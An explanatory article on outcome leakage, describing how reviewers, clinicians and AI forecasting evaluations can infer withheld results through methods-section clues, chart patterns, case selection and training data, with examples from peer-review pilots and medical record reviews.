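# Outcome leakage: how evaluators learn results that were meant to be hidden from them

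## What is outcome leakage?

Outcome leakage happens when someone judging a decision, a study or a piece of reasoning works out a result that was hidden from them. Some journals, medical researchers and testers of AI systems hide results from evaluators because people judge the same work differently once they know how it turned out. Results can leak without anyone cheating or noticing.

Outcome leakage can occur in tests of how well language models, the AI systems that generate text, forecast events. Researchers rarely want to wait years for an outcome, so they backtest by having the model forecast, from an earlier date, the answer to a question they can now settle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer is known to be no by 2025,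 so the question seems suitable for a backtest. But a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer the answer from the Queen's year of birth alone. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have had no answer yet and would not be in the test.

That forecaster is in the usual position of an evaluator. Nobody has told the forecaster the outcome (what happened after a decision, or the result or final answer that a study or piece of reasoning reached). The wording of the question doesn't reveal it either, but the forecaster can still deduce it with certainty.

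### Why evaluators go without the result

Results are hidden from evaluators to prevent outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision by its result when the result was not knowable at the time. The classic demonstration is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), in which 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct) and were reminded to rate the thinking behind it. The average was 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died.

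Across all the matched pairs, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They preferred it in 44% of pairs, preferred the failed version in 9%, and gave equal marks in the rest. The equal marks probably hide some of the effect, because each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

Baron and Hershey agree that a result sometimes carries information about the quality of a decision. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is reasonable evidence that there were warning signs. Baron and Hershey designed their later experiments to rule out this justification for judging by results. In one, 40 people rated choices between gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from -30 to 30, a man who gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when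 he lost. Ratings also changed with the results of gambles the man had turned down.

In the last experiment, each of 111 students read about another student who drew cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In some versions, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching is more sensible after a loss than after a win, because a black card is evidence of a bad deck, so the loser made the better decisions. Among students who read about two wins in this order, 13 became more willing to let the other student choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

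Outcome bias is related to the better-known hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Outcome bias can occur without that mistake, because the students saw the 8% death rate in both versions of the bypass case.

The bias persists even in people who disapprove of it. The experimenters asked the last eight subjects of the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, yet those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher. Eight people is a tiny sample, and the full experiment had only 20, but the basic effect has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants and a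 preregistered analysis plan, and found it again.

Knowing the outcome also sways professional evaluators. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam mark six fictitious cases. In each case the trainee settled on one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and never tested for a plausible alternative, such as a clot in the lung. Only the final paragraph, which gave the patient's outcome, varied. Trainees whose patients recovered averaged 6.26 out of 10, and trainees whose patients got worse averaged 5.25. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written feedback concerned the diagnostic process, so the comments would give a trainee little sign that the outcome had affected the mark.

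This is why the usual remedy is blinding, which means withholding information from evaluators so that it cannot affect their judgement. In *No Peeking*, an essay on peer review, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) argue that good motives are not enough once a reviewer has seen irrelevant information, and that hiding it is safer than trusting people to disregard it. Their main evidence concerns authors' names (reviewers judged a manuscript more favourably when it had a Nobel laureate's name on it), but the experiments on outcomes support the same conclusion.

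### Three settings

Evaluators work without seeing results in three main settings. Some journals have reviewers judge a research paper before they see what it found. Medical researchers read case files that leave out what happened to the patient, because an assessor who knows that a patient went on to have a cardiac event may rate the patient's history "highly suspicious", according to a protocol for reviewing studies of the HEART score, a tool for assessing emergency patients with possible heart trouble (*The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*). The newest setting is AI, where a person or a second model can grade a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, without seeing the answer, so that a lucky correct answer does not make a bad argument look sound.

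Journals do this in two ways. With a registered report, the journal accepts a paper on its question and methods before anyone collects or analyses the data, so there are no results to leak at that point. With results-masked review, or results-free review, the study is already finished, and its authors remove the results and discussion before submitting the paper. Both methods are meant to counter publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and reject null ones. In *BMC Psychology*'s results-free pilot, reviewers were to decide on provisional acceptance from the background and methods, and to see the results only in a second stage (*Preventing the ends from justifying the means*).

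The political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried both registered reports and masked papers in one special issue. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that the journal received 19 manuscripts, sent ten to reviewers and accepted three. The journal's regular editors wrote on the politics blog The Monkey Cage that some reviewers refused to believe the submissions were results-free. That suspicion would be misplaced for registered reports, which have no results yet to leak, but researchers submitting a masked paper may have known the results when they wrote the methods section. Neither format was common by 2020, when *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* found that 8% of surveyed editors accepted registered reports and 6% used results-free review.

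### When does a correct guess count as a leak?

A blinded evaluator can guess the outcome correctly without a leak. An evaluator who reads the facts that the bypass patient's physician had knows that 92 of every 100 such patients survive the operation. Guessing "survived" every time will be right about 92% of the time, even if the blinding worked perfectly. Good decisions also make good results more likely, so an evaluator who can recognise a good decision will tend to guess outcomes better than chance.

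Outcome leakage is an evaluator's ability to infer a withheld outcome better than the decision-time information allows. Decision-time information is what the decision-maker knew or could have known when deciding. The guess baseline is how often a well-informed judge would guess the outcome correctly from that information alone.

Suppose a hospital removes the endings from 100 case files, and the information available at decision time supports correct guesses on 70 of them. If the evaluators also guess 70 correctly, there is no sign of a leak, even though they are 20 points above a coin toss. If they guess 90 correctly, there is a large leak, because they are now right on two thirds of the 30 cases that a well-informed judge would get wrong. A score of 70 doesn't rule out a leak, however, since careless evaluators who would have managed only 60 unaided may have needed one to reach it.

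Medical researchers faced a similar problem in drug trials, where the treatment is hidden. Some trials end by asking patients or clinicians which drug they think each patient received. Sackett (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, objected that the answers mix up failures of blinding with good hunches about which drug works. In a trial with four treatments, luck alone gives 25% correct, but a clinician who rightly expected one drug to be the best could do better by noticing who recovered. Altman, Schulz and Moher (2004) raised a similar objection in the same correspondence. The objection also applies to tests for outcome leakage. Leakage probes, in which a person or model tries to guess the result from the redacted material, and blinding indices, which summarise how far such guesses beat chance, are hard to interpret without a baseline.

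A recent forecasting paper shows what happens without one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) flagged a question as "likely leaked" when three language models all gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. That caught 154 of 568 questions, or 27%. Some of those answers may well have been in the models' training data. But a question with an obvious answer would trip the same rule, and the rule cannot separate the two. (The paper's main results were qualitatively the same with and without the flagged questions.)

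The baseline also depends on who is guessing. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that language models predicted experimental results better than specialists did on a benchmark. If a model reads a masked neuroscience paper and identifies the finding more often than a professor would, it may just be better at forecasting. Showing that the result leaked would require comparing the model's accuracy with its own baseline rather than the professor's.

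### Which information should stay hidden

Ballantyne and Celniker offer a useful test for what to withhold. Information is task-relevant if it is good evidence for answering the evaluator's question and task-irrelevant otherwise, so its relevance can change with the question. A study's data are irrelevant while a reviewer is deciding whether the methods suit the research question, but relevant once the reviewer has to decide whether the conclusions follow. This is why registered reports and results-masked review have two stages.

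The test is harder to apply to decisions, because an outcome's relevance depends on how complete the file is. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier experiment in which a nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient either falls out or does not. If the file omits whether the patient was alert, a fall is some evidence that she was not, which the nurse could have seen. A reviewer who doesn't know about the fall therefore lacks relevant evidence. If the file fully describes the patient, the fall adds no evidence about the nurse's judgement. Blinding therefore works best when the file contains nearly everything the decision-maker knew.

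For the same reason, some revealing facts should be kept. The 8% death rate helps an evaluator guess how the bypass went, but the physician knew it too, and nobody can assess the decision without it.

### Four channels

Outcomes leak most obviously when authors remove the results from a paper but overlook a mention of them elsewhere, such as a line in the introduction about "the decline we document below". The strict form of results-free review that Findley and colleagues describe therefore requires that the manuscript not mention the results anywhere.

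Traces of later events are harder to spot because they don't state the result directly. A patient's chart might list a drug that doctors prescribe only after a heart attack. Paleka and colleagues found an example on the web. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the search to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

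Redaction, which means deleting or rewriting passages that state or suggest the outcome, can in principle deal with both of these, because both are in the text. It can't hide what the selection of a case reveals. A malpractice reviewer probably has a file because a patient came to harm, and Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The question about the Queen leaked its answer in this way. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers by having resolved in time for the test. Questions written after the event can leak more. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024, which someone would be unlikely to ask unless a body had been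 found there.

The remaining channel is what the evaluator already knows. A reviewer may have heard the paper at a conference, which is why *Comparative Political Studies* asked for credible documentation that the results of finished studies were not posted anywhere a reviewer could find them. With a language model, the outcome may be in the training data. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which those data contain little or nothing, offers some protection, but Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users and do not guarantee them. Researchers can also check the model's reasoning for facts from the future, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes such a check, acknowledges that finding none does not rule out that the model knew the outcome.

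An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how hard it is to confirm leakage through this channel. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no known meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November instead, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have come from training data later than the stated cutoff, but the press had been discussing a possible visit since October, and the researchers allow that the model may have guessed the most likely day.

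## How can a paper's methods section reveal its hidden results?

When authors remove the results from a finished paper, reviewers still see an introduction and a methods section that the authors usually wrote knowing the outcome. The authors may also have made some of the choices described there, such as how many people to test and whom to exclude, after looking at the data. A reviewer who recognises such a choice can sometimes make a good guess at the result.

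Many of the clues are signs of p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing an analysis until it gives a positive result. In many fields, a result counts as positive, or statistically significant, when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this striking would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, the editorial that launched *BMC Psychology*'s pilot, lists what researchers can do when an analysis misses that threshold: collect more data, remove an outlier, transform a variable, switch to another outcome measure, or change which covariates (other variables) the analysis adjusts for. They may then forget the failed attempts and write up the one that worked, often without meaning to deceive anyone. Researchers whose first analysis worked have little reason to do any of this, so signs of it in a methods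 section suggest that an early analysis failed and a later one succeeded.

### A sample larger than planned

Suppose a researcher plans to test 50 people, tests them, and gets a p-value of 0.08. Testing 20 more gives the study another chance. If the real effect is as large as it looked in the first 50 people, the p-value for all 70 will fall below 0.05 about 58% of the time. If there is no real effect at all, it will still do so about 18% of the time, far more often than the 5% that the threshold allows. (Both figures assume a simple test of an average with no correction for the extra look.)

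A researcher whose first p-value was 0.01 would have stopped at 50 participants, and one who got 0.70 would probably have given up. Enlarged samples therefore tend to come from studies whose first p-value was just above 0.05. Some of these stay above 0.05 after the extra recruiting, but journals receive fewer of them because researchers often don't write up null results (findings of no significant effect). The *BMC Psychology* editorial cites an analysis of 221 social science studies whose researchers were much more likely to write up strong results than null ones.

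Some invented numbers show how much a reviewer should read into an enlarged sample. Suppose a journal receives 200 masked papers, half of them with positive results, and that samples larger than planned appear in 30% of the positive papers and 10% of the rest. The reviewers will see 40 enlarged samples, 30 from positive papers and 10 from the others. Spotting one therefore raises the probability of a positive result from 50% to 75%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

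(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

The clue helps less across all 200 papers. A sample of the planned size only lowers the probability of a positive result from 50% to 44%, because 70 of the other 160 papers are positive. A reviewer who guessed "positive" for every enlarged sample and "not positive" for everything else would be right about 120 of the 200 papers, or 60%. If a well-informed judge could do no better than 50% from the original plans, the leak adds ten percentage points of accuracy, and nearly all of the reviewer's confident guesses would be about the 40 papers with enlarged samples.

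The answer also depends on how common positive results are. In this example the clue triples the odds of a positive result, which would raise a reviewer's estimate from 90% to 96%, or from 20% to 43%. Both starting points are plausible. The editorial cites a 2010 analysis in which more than 92% of psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypotheses, but positive results may be less common under masked review because authors with null results have a special reason to choose it. Zorana Zupan and colleagues at Cambridge, who wrote the first article to go through *BMC Psychology*'s results-free route, told the journal's publisher, BMC, that they chose it because their study had not supported its hypotheses and they knew about the bias against null results.

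If reviewers learn that authors use results-masked review to submit null results, they can guess that a paper's results are null before reading it. Findley and colleagues foresaw this problem after their pilot at *Comparative Political Studies*. Publishers have an interest in discouraging the assumption, and Wood (2017), in *Results masked review*, assures authors at the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* that they don't need null results to use the format.

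A planned extra look at the data can reveal more than an unplanned one. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that organises peer review of registered reports independently of journals, lets authors choose a variable sample size. They must state in advance when they will inspect the data, correct for the extra looks and set a final stopping rule. Suppose the plan is to test 100 people, stop if the result is significant, and otherwise continue to 200. Anyone who reads that plan in a finished paper and sees a final sample of 100 knows that the result was significant, even though the authors did nothing wrong.

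Unusual sample sizes or uneven groups are harder to interpret. A total of 67 might mean that the researchers ran the test after every few participants and stopped when the p-value dipped below 0.05, or that they stopped recruiting when the university term ended. Groups of 48 and 31 in an experiment that assigned people at random suggest that many people dropped out of one group or that the researchers excluded them. If the smaller group was taking a drug, a reviewer might suspect side effects, which would also be a result.

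### Choices that fit the data too well

An exclusion rule looks suspicious when its cutoff is oddly specific. In a study of reaction times, dropping answers faster than 100 milliseconds is normal, because people can't respond that quickly. Dropping answers slower than 2,340 milliseconds is harder to justify in advance, and a reviewer may suspect that the authors tried several cutoffs and kept the one that produced a significant result.

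Unusual transformations and covariates can be clues in the same way. If most researchers in a field analyse income in dollars, and a paper uses its square root, the authors may have tried dollars first. If a study of voting adjusts for whether people are left-handed, the authors may have tried many other variables first. These choices often have innocent explanations, though. For example, a few very high incomes can distort an average, and a transformation is a standard way to deal with them. The clue is stronger when the authors give no reason for the choice.

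Some choices of method suggest a null result. PCI Registered Reports advises authors who want to show that two conditions don't differ to consider equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is too small to matter. If a paper's introduction predicts a large difference but its methods section includes an equivalence test, the authors may have added the test after finding no difference. One of the three studies in the *Comparative Political Studies* pilot found no evidence that images of authoritarian leaders increased support for the regime in the United Arab Emirates, so its authors tested whether a small sample or poor measurement could explain this. They had designed the study before collecting any data, so these tests gave the reviewers no early hint of the result. In a masked version of a finished paper, a description of the same tests would have strongly suggested a null result.

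Hypotheses can also reveal the results if researchers wrote them to fit the findings, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Suppose a paper's hypothesis is that a reading programme will help girls in rural schools but nobody else. Unless a theory supports that prediction, a reviewer may conclude that girls in rural schools were the only group with a significant improvement.

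Reviewers in the *Comparative Political Studies* pilot complained about the opposite fault, which Findley and colleagues call hypothesis trolling. Some authors listed so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed, and reviewers were quick to reject this. One reviewer commented that most papers probably begin this way, and that authors construct the theory afterwards and sell it on the strength of the results. Authors with finished papers therefore have an incentive to submit a short, confident list of hypotheses, which reviewers prefer but which may reveal more than a long list about which predictions came true.

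A paper's tone may also hint at its results. Matt Winters, a political scientist who reviewed for the pilot, told The Monkey Cage that it made him think about how much he can be swayed by persuasive writing that was influenced by the results. Authors who are pleased with their findings probably write more confident introductions.

Several weak clues can add up. With the invented figures above, a second clue as strong as the enlarged sample would raise a reviewer's estimate that the result is positive from 75% to 90%. This assumes that the two clues are independent both among positive papers and among the rest, which they probably aren't. A researcher who adds participants after a near-miss may also be more likely to try different exclusions, so the second clue would add less than the first.

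### Later experiments, titles and preprints

Papers with several experiments are especially hard to mask. If the second experiment tests whether "the effect" persists when the experimenter leaves the room, the first found an effect. Authors can reword that sentence, but they can't easily disguise the design, because the second experiment would have had little point if the first had failed.

The size of a second experiment can reveal how large the first effect was. Researchers often choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To compare two groups, they need about 64 people per group if the groups differ by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), and about 26 if they differ by 0.8 standard deviations. A reviewer who reads that the second experiment had 26 people per group, and that this number was based on the first result, can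 infer that the first effect was about 0.8 standard deviations. The last experiment in a paper leaks least in this way, because no later experiment builds on it.

PCI Registered Reports deals with this by letting authors add experiments to an approved paper one at a time. Reviewers already know the earlier result when they judge each follow-up proposal, so it doesn't need to be hidden. Authors can also include pilot studies in their first submission, but the main study has to be worth doing regardless of how the pilots turned out.

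In some research, each step depends on what the previous one found. A historian may choose which archive to visit next based on what they found in the last one. Findley and colleagues received no qualitative submissions, and they argue that researchers cannot describe some exploratory and historical work without referring to the data. Removing the results from such a paper would also remove much of its method.

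Titles are easier to fix. The study in the United Arab Emirates is titled "The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography: An Experimental Test", which would suit any result. PCI Registered Reports lets authors change their title to reflect the results, but only at the second stage, after reviewers have approved the plan. A masked paper needs a neutral title from the start, and if its authors have already presented the work under a more revealing one, a reviewer may remember it.

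Rewording a paper doesn't hide its results once a preprint is online. Findley and colleagues say that results-free review will not work if authors have to strip the results out of papers that have already circulated. But papers kept private get less feedback. The pilot's submissions had missed the usual rounds of presentation and criticism, and some were less developed than the journal's normal ones. *A Letter to the Editor* points out that reviewers can also use registration numbers and preprints to identify authors whose names a journal has hidden. A reviewer who does this may well find their results.

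### Why registered reports are safer

All of these clues depend on someone knowing the result, or at least having looked at the data, before writing the paper. In a registered report submitted before the study begins, an odd exclusion rule may be a bad idea, but it can't reflect the results. Reviewers can still guess the results from theory and earlier research, which is just the guess baseline. The authors also can't change their framing later to fit the results. PCI Registered Reports requires the introduction and hypotheses to stay the same in the final paper, apart from changes of tense and corrections of errors.

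In results-masked review, the authors usually already know the results. Locascio, a biostatistician who has long argued for the format, reasons that reviewers cannot base a decision on results they don't know. Under Locascio's scheme, authors submit a complete manuscript as they do now, and the editor sends reviewers only the introduction, the methods and any supporting material about methods. This is convenient, but nobody rewrites those sections after the results are removed. Zupan and colleagues also prepared their manuscript in the usual way, then submitted the sections one after another.

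Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the regular editors of *Comparative Political Studies*, raised a related objection on The Monkey Cage. They argued that reviewers are less likely than under ordinary review to catch authors who rewrite their designs in light of their findings and then withhold those findings. They don't think preregistration (publicly recording a plan before the study) solves this, because authors could register several designs and submit only the one that worked.

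Registered reports can have the same problem when the data already exist, as they do for a study of old census records. Some journals refuse such proposals. PCI Registered Reports accepts them but grades how much the authors have seen, on a scale where higher numbers mean better protection:

| Level | What the authors know at submission |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they have not accessed them |
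| 4 | The authors certify that they have not accessed the data |
| 3 | The authors have accessed the data but certify that they have not looked at them |
| 2 | The authors have seen some of the data but certify that they have not seen the key variables |
| 1 | The authors have seen the key variables but certify that they have not run the planned analyses |
| 0 | The authors already know the outcome, and the platform will not consider the study |

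At levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to take precautions, such as using a stricter statistical threshold, handing the work to a blinded analyst, or reporting how the answer changes across many reasonable analyses. A project that combines several datasets gets the lowest level that applies to any of them. Authors who start collecting data before the platform has accepted their plan drop from level 6 to level 3 or below.

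The scale grades the authors' knowledge rather than the reviewers', but it is useful for judging leakage because authors can't reveal a result they don't know. At level 6, the clues in the methods section are harmless. At level 2, an author who has seen half the variables might have a hunch about the result and write a hypothesis to suit it. The scale's weakness is that levels 1 to 4 rely on the authors' word. *Our workflow for Registered Reports submissions*, from the journal *Evidence-Based Toxicology*, has a similar rule that authors declare in their cover letter how far they have seen or analysed the data.

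Reviews of existing studies can never reach level 6, because the studies they summarise are already available. PCI Registered Reports puts most of these reviews at levels 1 to 3 and generally waives the extra precautions. Their reviewers may know the literature as well as the authors do, and no edit to the methods section will stop them from guessing the results.

### What the two pilots tested

Neither of the best-known pilots of results-free review shows whether reviewers can work out the hidden results. At *Comparative Political Studies*, nine of the 19 submissions and two of the three accepted papers described studies that nobody had carried out yet. For the third accepted paper, on the courts that audit Brazilian politicians, the authors had collected the data but not analysed them, and gave reviewers a detailed analysis plan instead of results.

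Michael Findley, one of the special issue's editors, said in Retraction Watch's *We're blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* that neither referees nor editors had any indication of the results when they made their decisions. This is almost certainly true of the three accepted papers, because nobody had results for them yet. The pilot therefore accepted no paper whose authors knew their results and hid them. Findley and colleagues do not describe asking reviewers to guess the results of any submission. Ansell and Samuels said the journal was unlikely to repeat the pilot.

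*BMC Psychology*'s pilot came closer to a real test, because authors could submit finished studies. Button, Clark and colleagues reported in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* that 14 of the first 50 submissions (28%) had joined the pilot and six of them had received a first decision. The same reviewers read the full version of any paper the journal accepted in principle, and the journal could reverse its decision only if the results or discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without justification.

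Button and colleagues planned to measure the share of accepted papers with positive, unclear and null findings, along with the quality of the methods, the editors' decisions, the time taken, and how willing people were to take part. They did not plan to record reviewers' guesses about the hidden results, and without those the share of null findings would be hard to interpret. A large share might mean that the masking worked, or that authors like Zupan's team had brought their null results to a journal that promised not to count them against a paper. The same reviewers had to return for the full paper, so the journal could have asked them for a guess with little extra effort. Zupan and colleagues warned that, without formal evaluation, the format could offer false reassurance by appearing to deal with bias when it didn't.

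### When a clue is also a flaw

One could object that reviewers should notice these things. If researchers tested 20 extra people because the results from the first 50 were disappointing, and didn't correct for it, the study is flawed. By Ballantyne and Celniker's standard, the enlarged sample is task-relevant because it is good evidence about whether the methods are sound. A reviewer can object to it whatever the study found.

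This reply is right about the objection, but a reviewer who notices the extra participants may also conclude that the study found something, and that belief can affect the rest of the review. In a 1977 experiment that the *BMC Psychology* editorial describes, Michael Mahoney sent referees versions of a manuscript with identical introductions and methods but different results. The referees rated the methods far more highly when the results were positive than when they were negative. The editorial also notes that readers tend to dismiss a null result because the sample was small, but give a significant result credit for appearing despite a small sample. A reviewer who has only guessed the result could make either mistake.

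Hiding the clues would often make the review worse. Locascio includes sample size and the choice of analysis among the things reviewers should judge, so an editor can't delete them. An author who candidly writes "we tested 20 more people because the p-value was 0.08" reveals more about the results than one who simply reports a sample of 70, but it would be a mistake for a journal to prefer the vaguer sentence just to prevent leaks.

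Registration records also help a reviewer guess a trial's result. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* argues that reviewers need to compare a trial report with its registration and protocol, and that hiding the authors' identities prevents this. The same comparison shows whether the sample grew or an outcome measure changed.

One compromise for finished studies with a registered plan would be to show reviewers only the plan at first. They could criticise the intended sample and analysis, and learn about any departures when they see the results. Reviewers at the first stage then couldn't infer anything about the results from the addition of extra participants, but the journal would have to be willing to withdraw its provisional acceptance if the departures were serious.

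## How do case records reveal what happened next?

A reviewer can often work out how a case ended from the medical chart, even without the last page. Unlike most people who write up a finished study, doctors and nurses write most of a chart before they know the outcome, so an entry made at the time of a decision can't reveal more than they knew. But what they write later depends on how the patient is doing. Staff write more and order extra tests when a patient gets worse, and they stop writing when the patient dies or goes home.

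### Clues in charts, logs and legal files

The end of a chart is often the clearest clue to the outcome. A patient who recovers usually leaves hospital with a discharge letter, a list of medicines and a follow-up appointment. If a chart has none of these, the patient may have died or moved to another hospital.

A burst of entries also suggests an emergency, even if an editor has deleted the entry that names it, because a nurse might check a stable patient's blood pressure every hour and a collapsing patient's every two minutes. Unusual tests and transfers can show what kind of emergency it was. For example, a brain scan for someone with a sprained wrist suggests that the person fainted or hit their head.

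Engineers' incident logs have similar patterns. Suppose a reviewer has to judge whether an engineer was right to approve a software update at 14:00. If the log has about one entry an hour until then and 30 entries in the next ten minutes, the update probably broke something.

Late additions can reveal more, because the people who write them know the outcome. A doctor who hears in the morning that a patient has died may go back to the chart to explain a decision. An editor can easily spot a phrase like "in retrospect". A note that the patient denied arm pain is harder to spot because it looks neutral. It can still hint at the outcome, since people seldom go back to a chart to record that a symptom was absent unless it has turned out to matter.

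Legal files contain documents that only a dispute produces, such as a lawyer's request that a hospital preserve its records, or an expert's report on one particular X-ray. The expert's report also shows the reviewer where to look. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois, on how hard it is to defend a radiologist for missing an abnormality that even the jurors can see once someone has pointed it out.

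### One chart, four redactions

An invented emergency department chart shows how these clues remain after editing. Doctors often repeat the test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, because its level can take hours to rise.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:05 | Nurse: man, 58, burning chest pain since dinner, history of acid reflux |
| 18:40 | Doctor: heart tracing normal, troponin normal. Probably reflux. Give antacid, keep overnight, no repeat troponin |
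| 19:00, 20:00, 21:00 | Nurse: pulse and blood pressure normal |
| 21:40, 21:44, 21:46, 21:49 | Nurse: blood pressure falling |
| 21:52 | Nurse: called cardiac team |
| 22:15 | Transfer to catheter laboratory |
| 22:55 | Patient died |
| 09:20 next day | Doctor, addition to 18:40 note: patient denied arm pain when asked |

A reviewer has to judge whether the doctor should have repeated the troponin test. The editor first removes the line that records the death. The reviewer can still read that the cardiac team came and that the patient went to a catheter laboratory, where cardiologists open blocked arteries, so the pain almost certainly came from his heart. The record has no later notes from a cardiac ward, which suggests that he died.

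Next, the editor removes everything from the call to the cardiac team onwards. The reviewer now sees three hourly checks, then four checks in nine minutes, and then nothing. The cause could be a heart attack, a bleeding ulcer or something else, but the patient was clearly in serious trouble three hours after the doctor's decision. To remove this clue, the editor has to cut every nursing entry after 18:40, including the normal ones.

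The doctor's addition remains because the hospital's software stores it with the 18:40 note. A reviewer who sees that the doctor returned nearly 15 hours later to record the absence of arm pain will suspect a heart attack. Deleting the addition prevents this but may remove a relevant fact. If the doctor did ask about arm pain, the answer was known when the decision was made, and without it the reviewer may conclude that the doctor never asked. The editor can't tell whether the doctor remembered the question accurately or reconstructed it after the death.

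The file now contains only what the nurse and doctor wrote by 18:40. But if it arrives with a covering letter from the hospital's mortality committee, the reviewer knows that the patient died, and chest pain is the only likely cause in the file. The question about the troponin test is also a clue, because it suggests that the missing test made a difference. The editor can hide why the case was chosen by removing the letter, adding charts from patients who had the same complaint and recovered, cutting every chart at the equivalent point, and asking the same questions about each one.

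Even then, the reviewer can learn something from the mix of cases. Suppose 2% of patients with notes like these are having a heart attack. If the editor mixes ten heart attacks with 30 cases of reflux, a reviewer who knows the proportions should start each chart assuming a 25% chance of a heart attack. The editor would need 490 harmless charts instead of 30 to bring that down to 2%. The higher starting estimate doesn't help the reviewer tell one chart from another, but it could make the reviewer harsher on every doctor in the set. The reviewer may also notice real warning signs in the 18:40 note, but the doctor had that information when making the decision.

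### Files chosen because someone died

Reviews of hospital deaths often don't try to hide the outcome, because researchers choose the files of patients who died. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* acknowledges that its reviewers knew every patient had died and may have blamed deaths on errors that did not cause them. It argues that this bias strengthens its main finding, that few deaths were preventable, because hindsight would inflate the number. The argument is sound, but it only works for low numbers. If the reviewers had called half the deaths preventable, nobody could tell how much of that figure was due to hindsight.

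*Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a nationwide review of Dutch records, has the same limitation and warns that it may overestimate how many harmful events occurred and how many were preventable. Researchers can partly address this by also reviewing some survivors, as they did in *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*. If reviewers find as many problems in the survivors' care as in the care of patients who died, they have less reason to blame the problems for the deaths.

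How cases are selected can also leak information about a test result. In *Fetal heart rate patterns associated with acidemia at fetal blood sampling*, one specialist interpreted recordings of babies' heartbeats during labour without seeing their blood test results. But the study included only babies whose doctors had a reason to take a blood sample, so anyone who knew this could infer that each baby had already caused some concern.

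### Re-reading mammograms

Radiologists face the selection problem when they check whether a colleague missed a cancer. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Reviewers re-examine the earlier mammogram for signs of the tumour. If they know that the woman developed cancer, they are likely to keep looking until they find something.

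Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, tested a more thorough way to hide outcomes. Some radiologists read mammograms from women with interval cancers during routine screening, without knowing that these cases were included. Others knew that they were reviewing interval cancers. The informed radiologists flagged six of the 21 cancers more often than the uninformed ones did. There was no difference for 14, and one uninformed radiologist spotted a cancer that every informed radiologist missed. The pilot was small, but it suggests that knowing why a case was selected can change what an expert sees in it.

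Slipping old cases into routine work is difficult, and the review *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* found that researchers more often mix the cancers with normal mammograms. The share of cancers can be much higher than in normal screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists 242 mammograms from Swiss women with interval cancers and 90 normal ones, which were included to discourage the radiologists from assuming that they could always find something. But 73% of the set came from women with cancer, so a radiologist who assumed that a mammogram came from a woman with cancer would usually have been right.

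The researchers analysed 119 of the cancers in detail. At the original screening, radiologists sent 26% of these women's mammograms to a joint discussion, compared with about 10% of all mammograms in the programme. On re-reading, 54% went to discussion. Some of the increase is probably because three radiologists re-read the mammograms, instead of the programme's usual two, and any of them could trigger a discussion. The reviewers' suspicion about the set may explain some of the rest. They judged that 31% of the cancers were potentially missed.

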